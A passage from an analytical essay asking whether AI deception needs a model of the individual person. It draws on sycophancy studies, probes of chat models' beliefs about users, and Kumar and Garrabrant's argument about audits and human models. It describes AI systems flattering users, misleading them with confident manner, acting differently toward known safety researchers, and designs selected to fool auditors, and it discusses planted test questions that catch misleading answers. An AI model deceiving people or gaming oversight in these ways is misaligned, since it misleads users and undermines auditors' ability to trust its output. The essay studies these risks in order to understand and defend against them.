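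Having a model of the target does not guarantee success either. If a friend warns the poker player's opponent during a break about his habits, his model of her will be wrong until he can tell from her play that she knows. She can also play partly at random or ignore his manner.

The argument is strongest for long relationships in which people soon see the results, and weakest when someone asks a stranger a single question and will never check the answer.

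### Learning which claims to avoid

People check claims against their own beliefs, many of which they share with others. Almost anyone would reject the claim that there is an elephant in the garden, for example. An optimizer can therefore learn from pooled feedback which claims to avoid, just as it learns which manner to adopt, without modelling any individual's beliefs.

Suppose that a well-presented falsehood convinces 60 per cent of people who know nothing against it and 5 per cent of people who do.

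| Share of people who know something against the claim | Share of all people it convinces |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 3% | 58% |

An optimizer that is free to choose its claims will settle on ones that few people can contradict. With the bouncing ball, feedback from students who know that energy never disappears would soon eliminate the answer that the energy gets used up. If the students couldn't tell which of the remaining answers, heat or gravity, was right, they might give the higher rating to whichever sounded more expert. If the raters included enough physics teachers, the gravity answer would lose too.

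This is a serious reply to Mercier, because it means a generic display can include what is claimed as well as how it is said. But the optimizer has to give up falsehoods about things people know well, and the simplest way to avoid rejection on those subjects is to be right. The shared knowledge of the people who give feedback therefore protects others, including those who lack it.

Avoiding unpopular claims also works only if the deceiver doesn't mind which falsehood people accept. A chatbot trained on approval may not need to convince anyone of a particular answer, but a fraudster does, because only certain lies will get him the money or hide what he has done.

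### Private evidence and secret tests

Suppose a landlord skipped the yearly boiler inspection and has to convince his tenants that an engineer came on Tuesday. Most of them were at work, so a neat certificate on headed paper will satisfy them, but it won't convince the one tenant who was at home all day and knows that nobody came. The landlord could use feedback from tenants in other buildings to learn what a convincing certificate looks like, but not to learn who was at home on Tuesday.

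The landlord can reduce this risk without knowing anything about her, by being vague. If the certificate gives only the month, one day at home doesn't disprove it. But a wary tenant can ask for the date. Similarly, a detective who has found a suspect's fingerprints on a briefcase can keep quiet about them and ask whether the suspect ever touched it. Neither a confident manner nor a good understanding of people in general helps the suspect choose between yes and no, because he needs to know what this detective has found. OpenAI's o3 faced a similar problem with Moore's rational program and did no better than chance.

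Private evidence helps only if people act on it. The tenant may see the official certificate and decide she must have missed the engineer, much as the radiologists gave up correct readings of images they could see for themselves.

An overseer can also create private evidence by secretly including questions whose answers she already knows. Suppose these make up 5 per cent of the questions she gives an AI model, and a single wrong answer to one of them would lead her to investigate. The chance that $m$ wrong answers all escape notice is then $0.95^m$, which is about 36 per cent for 20 wrong answers and 5 per cent for 60. Presenting its answers well doesn't help the model, because she only has to compare them with the ones she already has. Knowing her beliefs and habits wouldn't help either, unless the model could work out which questions she had planted.

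The planted questions have to look like ordinary ones. If they differ in some regular way, training could produce a model that is accurate on such questions and misleading on others. Williams's model got normal scores on standard tests partly because the tests hardly resembled its conversations with the users it had learned to exploit.

If the overseer also uses the results from the planted questions for training, the model will tend to become more accurate on the kinds of question she can plant. It may not improve on questions whose answers she doesn't know, which are often the ones she needs help with.

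## Whether a learned display is itself a model of people

The landlord with the neat certificate may know nothing about any particular tenant, but he knows something about tenants in general. Similarly, training a chatbot to sound sure builds a fact about readers into it. If that fact counts as a model of people, the counter-argument only replaces one kind of model with another.

### Predicting a donor with and without his beliefs

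In a 2012 online discussion, people argued about whether an AI would need theory of mind to manipulate humans. Those who thought it wouldn't pointed out that any optimizer can learn that some states lead to others, without labelling any of them "lying". For example, people become willing to spend more after someone mentions a high number, and a program could discover this by trying different numbers.

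Their main example was a man who gives to charity and believes that a red light blinking before nine in the morning is a message from God that he has been giving too little. One system models this belief and predicts that he will give more if it shows him the light. Another has only a record that he has given 20 per cent more on days when he saw the light. Both systems can get money out of him by showing him the light.

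A sceptic asked about a record-based system that could also predict how the man would explain his donation. If it predicted that he would mention God's message, and otherwise matched the belief-based system, the two sides would be disagreeing only about terminology. The other side agreed that it would be unhelpful to say such a system lacked theory of mind, and maintained only that a system could do a lot without being able to make that prediction.

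The distinction matters when the two systems make different predictions. Suppose a priest persuades the man that God doesn't send messages through lights. The belief-based system, if it learns of this, will predict that the light will stop working, while the record-based system will still predict a 20 per cent increase. If its record covers 50 mornings with the light and it averages over all of them, it will need another 50 with no effect before its estimate falls to 10 per cent. A chatbot that has learned only that confidence wins approval has the same problem when its readers start to distrust confidence.

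Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, find a similar ambiguity in research on whether language models have theory of mind. Some researchers mean that a model gives the same answers as people about what others think, while others mean that it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. A good test score doesn't establish the second, stronger claim. To test whether an animal recognises itself, psychologists mark its forehead with a red dot and show it a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its camera registers a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising anything. Putting the dot on someone else would reveal this, because the robot would still touch its own forehead.

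A system that succeeds at many different tasks is harder to explain as a collection of separate tricks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. If this carries over to an environment made of people, a system that could bring about many different beliefs in them would have to contain a predictive model of them. The proof gives no reason to expect such a model in a system that has only learned a manner that wins approval. Even a predictive model of people might consist of records like the one about the light, with nothing in it that corresponds to a belief.

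### Four grades of modelling

A system's output can depend on the person in front of it to different degrees.

| Grade | What the output depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed display | Nothing about the person | An orchid's scent, or the robot hand in front of the camera |
| General rule | What the person has just said | Agreeing with whatever opinion a user states |
| Inferred traits | What the person's words suggest about who they are | Suggesting cheaper holidays to someone who seems to have little money |
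| Tracked beliefs | What the person knows and suspects, updated over time | Barbara choosing what to tell Andy |

A system models an individual only when it infers that person's traits or tracks their beliefs. Sycophancy is a general rule, since it requires no model of the user. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) applies the term only when the user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves, the AI model moves towards it, and the answer loses some independent judgment as a result, so warmth alone isn't enough.

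This rule can be learned from a modest reward. *PARROT* (2025) reports that in Sharma and colleagues' analysis of about 15,000 comparisons between answers, matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6 per cent.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the person matters. They gave seven language models four-option multiple-choice questions and added a sentence in which the user said a particular wrong answer was right. On average, the models chose that answer 63.7 per cent of the time. A model that got 60 per cent of the questions right and spread its mistakes evenly would choose any particular wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time.

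The researchers then had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert such as a professor. This changed agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. In the two models they examined more closely, the internal activity for the different levels of expertise largely overlapped. The models responded to the opinion almost regardless of who held it.

The seven models included OPT and Pythia, which were trained to predict text and not to win human approval. Every model agreed at least 46.6 per cent of the time, so a system can learn this behaviour from text alone. OPT and Pythia may simply have repeated the letter they had just read, much as the robot touches its forehead.

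Other rules respond to more of what the person says. *SyPS* (2026) finds that sycophancy depends on how a model responds to social cues in the prompt, and notes that real users often express confidence, distress or a wish for validation. A rule that responds to enough of these cues starts to look like a judgment about the person.

It is hard to tell from the output which process produced it. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used prompts to make a model agree with people out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, across 948 situations. A classifier that read only the replies identified the prompt 57.8 per cent of the time, while one that read the model's internal activity made no mistakes. That activity also reflects the prompt, so the second classifier may have done little more than detect the instructions. When the researchers removed the instructions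 and let the situation create the pressure, the classifier was still right 96.7 per cent of the time, but differences between the situations could explain that result.

### Whether chatbots infer who they are talking to

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) looked for inferred traits inside a chat model with 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on thousands of artificial conversations to identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes had nearly perfect accuracy on artificial conversations and averaged 80 per cent on real ones, according to *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025).

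A probe may respond only to the user's words, without showing that the model has drawn any conclusion about the user. Viegas (2024) puts the question as "a world model or a word model?" If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe for socioeconomic status predicts that the user is wealthy, but it may only be detecting associations with the car's name.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training a classifier on the text of the conversations, with no access to the model. It was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 94 to 98 per cent for the published probes. The artificial users had been written to reveal their traits, so the model's inferences could add almost nothing. Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The same doubt applies to *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), whose probes reached 100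 per cent accuracy on short introductions by imaginary users.

Changing the model's internal activity while leaving the text alone gives better evidence. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with three chat models of seven to eight billion parameters in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. One copy of a model read a conversation. A second copy learned to reproduce the first copy's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 traits from income to whether the user meant harm. Its only information about the conversation was 128 numbers computed from the first copy's internal activity, so those numbers had to contain whatever the model had concluded about the user.

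The researchers then edited the numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, edits aimed at one trait changed 78 per cent of the answers about it, compared with 13 per cent for random edits of the same size. Making the user seem well-meaning reduced the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 62 per cent. Editing the user's apparent gender affected refusals about as little as a random edit did. A classifier that reads only the text can't account for this, because the text stayed the same.

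It is less clear that the numbers describe a person. Edits aimed at one trait also changed 37 per cent of the answers about other traits. The directions for harmful intent, distrust of AI, low tolerance for errors and a hostile style were almost the same, so the model may have something closer to a single measure of how hostile a conversation is. Only about a fifth of what the numbers contained varied between users, and the default user was a well-meaning, middle-income European man. On this evidence, the models represent a general population, with a small correction for the individual.

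Newer models can also recognise particular people. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the email address, name and job of 280 users, some well known, and compared how the models behaved. The average differences were small, but Claude Sonnet 5 was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Eight of the ten users with the largest overall effects were AI safety researchers. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in under 3 per cent of their written reasoning, but their behaviour still changed.

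This effect matters for audits because the people who check AI models are often well-known researchers, and tests with invented names would miss it. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the effect.

### Keeping track of what someone believes

A deceiver can know who a person is without knowing what that person has noticed. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that keep information about one user across many requests and assemble the relevant parts for each new one. Such a record could include what the user already knows, information the landlord lacked.

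Nguyen reports that probes can find representations of what characters in a story believe, including false beliefs, and that altering these representations changes a model's answers about those beliefs. This goes beyond matching words, but answering questions about a character is easier than keeping track of what a listener believes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates predicting another agent's mental states from adapting one's own behaviour to those predictions. OpenAI's o3 showed a gap of this kind in Moore's game, where it rarely asked what the target knew when it couldn't see that information. The agents that keep records of their users may narrow the gap simply by having more information.

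### The case against human models

In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue for work on AI systems that don't model people, partly because models of people make manipulation easier. A system trying to hide its activity or break into a secure computer could use such a model to infer what mistakes people make, which loopholes they overlook and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant also think it would take only a small change to turn a system with accurate models of humans into one that uses those models to manipulate people.

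A commenter objected that a police data scientist might train a program to predict which crimes detectives will solve, and nobody would worry that it was close to a program that commits the perfect crime. The objection is fair for a program that only outputs a probability, but weaker for a system that already pursues its own goals and could use the prediction to choose its actions.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs, because a mistake in a system that knows what people want can produce exactly what they don't want. Another commenter mentioned a case from OpenAI in which a programming error flipped the sign of a language model's reward. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers slept through the training and found the problem only after it finished.

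Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and its plans for some imaginary cities look good to auditors, with sensible arguments and metrics. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, this is strong evidence that the plans are good, since the AI couldn't have aimed at appearance alone. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may have put some of its effort into winning approval, and the auditors can't detect this by their own judgment. They compare the AI to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, so that a higher score reveals less about what she knows.

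### How audits select for designs that fool the auditor

Leaving out human models doesn't remove this problem, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. When auditors find a flaw, developers change the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours designs that get past the auditors, even if no version of the system contains any representation of them.

The harm this does depends on what developers do after a rejection. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* argues that trying again at random is far safer than training a system until it passes. Suppose that 10 of 100 designs are good, and that auditors approve nine of the good ones and nine of the 90 bad ones. Half of the approved designs are then good, compared with a tenth of all the designs. That share stays the same however many designs the auditors test, as long as developers keep producing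 them the same way.

Now suppose the developers repair the 81 bad designs that failed. Nine become good, 36 keep a flaw that the auditors can no longer see, and 36 still fail.

| | Good designs approved | Bad designs approved | Share of approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers discard the failures | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Developers repair the failures | 18 | 45 | 29% |

The repairs doubled the number of good designs, but approval is now weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant consider the pressure from audits weaker than the pressure inside a system that models approval, because audits happen occasionally while such a system aims at approval all the time.

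### Human models that nobody put there

A system can acquire information about people even if its developers try to prevent it. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that a transit system has to suit its passengers, and that even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who designed them. One commenter on their essay went further, arguing that almost any practical way of dividing up the world reflects human concerns. For example, a measure of an AI's side effects has to ignore some changes, such as those in the exact position of every air molecule, and its designers will tend to choose which ones based on what people care about.

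The same commenter feared that reducing the total amount of human modelling might leave only the implicit kind, which is harder to inspect. One reply was that the aim is to avoid particular dangers, such as manipulation, and that this doesn't require removing every human concept from a system. This seems right, since a program that ignores air molecules reflects a human priority, but that doesn't help it deceive anybody.

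A harder objection is that leaving out human models gives up too much usefulness. An AI could do an enormous number of things, and picking out the few that people want takes a lot of information about them. A system without that information may be of little use, while one that has it understands people well enough to raise the original worries. The objection is strongest for chatbots and assistants, which learn from human writing and ratings, and weakest for tasks like theorem proving, where the goal is easy to state.

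### What generic trust cues imply for such systems

The counter-argument can seem to support three conclusions about AI, which should be considered separately. One is that deception doesn't require a model of the individual. A fixed display of generic cues, or a rule like sycophancy, is enough to mislead many people who have nothing to check a claim against. Removing a chatbot's information about its users would therefore leave much of its ability to mislead them intact.

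A deceiver needs no model of the population it deceives at the moment of deceiving. An orchid has no model of anything, and a chatbot trained with RLHF would go on sounding sure if its developers deleted the reward model. But the reward model was itself a population model, and even the orchid's display, which involved no such model, was shaped by the responses of the pollinators it deceives. These examples therefore give no reason to think that a system could acquire generic cues without any contact with people's responses or writing.

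The last conclusion is that withholding human data makes a system safe. Generic cues are a reason to doubt the weaker measure of withholding only data about individuals, but they don't show that withholding all human data would be useless. If anything, they support Kumar and Garrabrant, since a system that has never been exposed to human text or approval lacks the usual source of the cues. They suggest, among other things, training an AI in a computer-generated virtual world, which seems much less likely than human text and video to teach it about people.

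Such a system could still get some cues in other ways. Its designers might write software that presents its results with neat charts and headed sections, which would make a bad plan look the same as a good one. Ordinary computation also produces some cues. A program can report a figure to six decimal places and never contradict itself, and people and language models both tend to read precision and consistency as signs of reliability.

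Audits would supply the rest, but slowly. Each verdict is either "approve" or "reject", so 20 of them can distinguish between at most $2^{20}$ possibilities, or about a million. That is enough to pick out an unusually persuasive design if the system already produces one, but far from enough to teach it to write persuasive English. Repairs carry far more information, because the developers who make them know what a good design should look like.

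Even a system that picked up none of these cues could be dangerous. Its transit plan might contain a flaw that no auditor can recognise, and the auditors would approve it even though nothing had misled them. In theorem proving, a program can check every step in the auditor's place, but no such checker exists for a city's transport, so people would have to judge the plan by what they can see.
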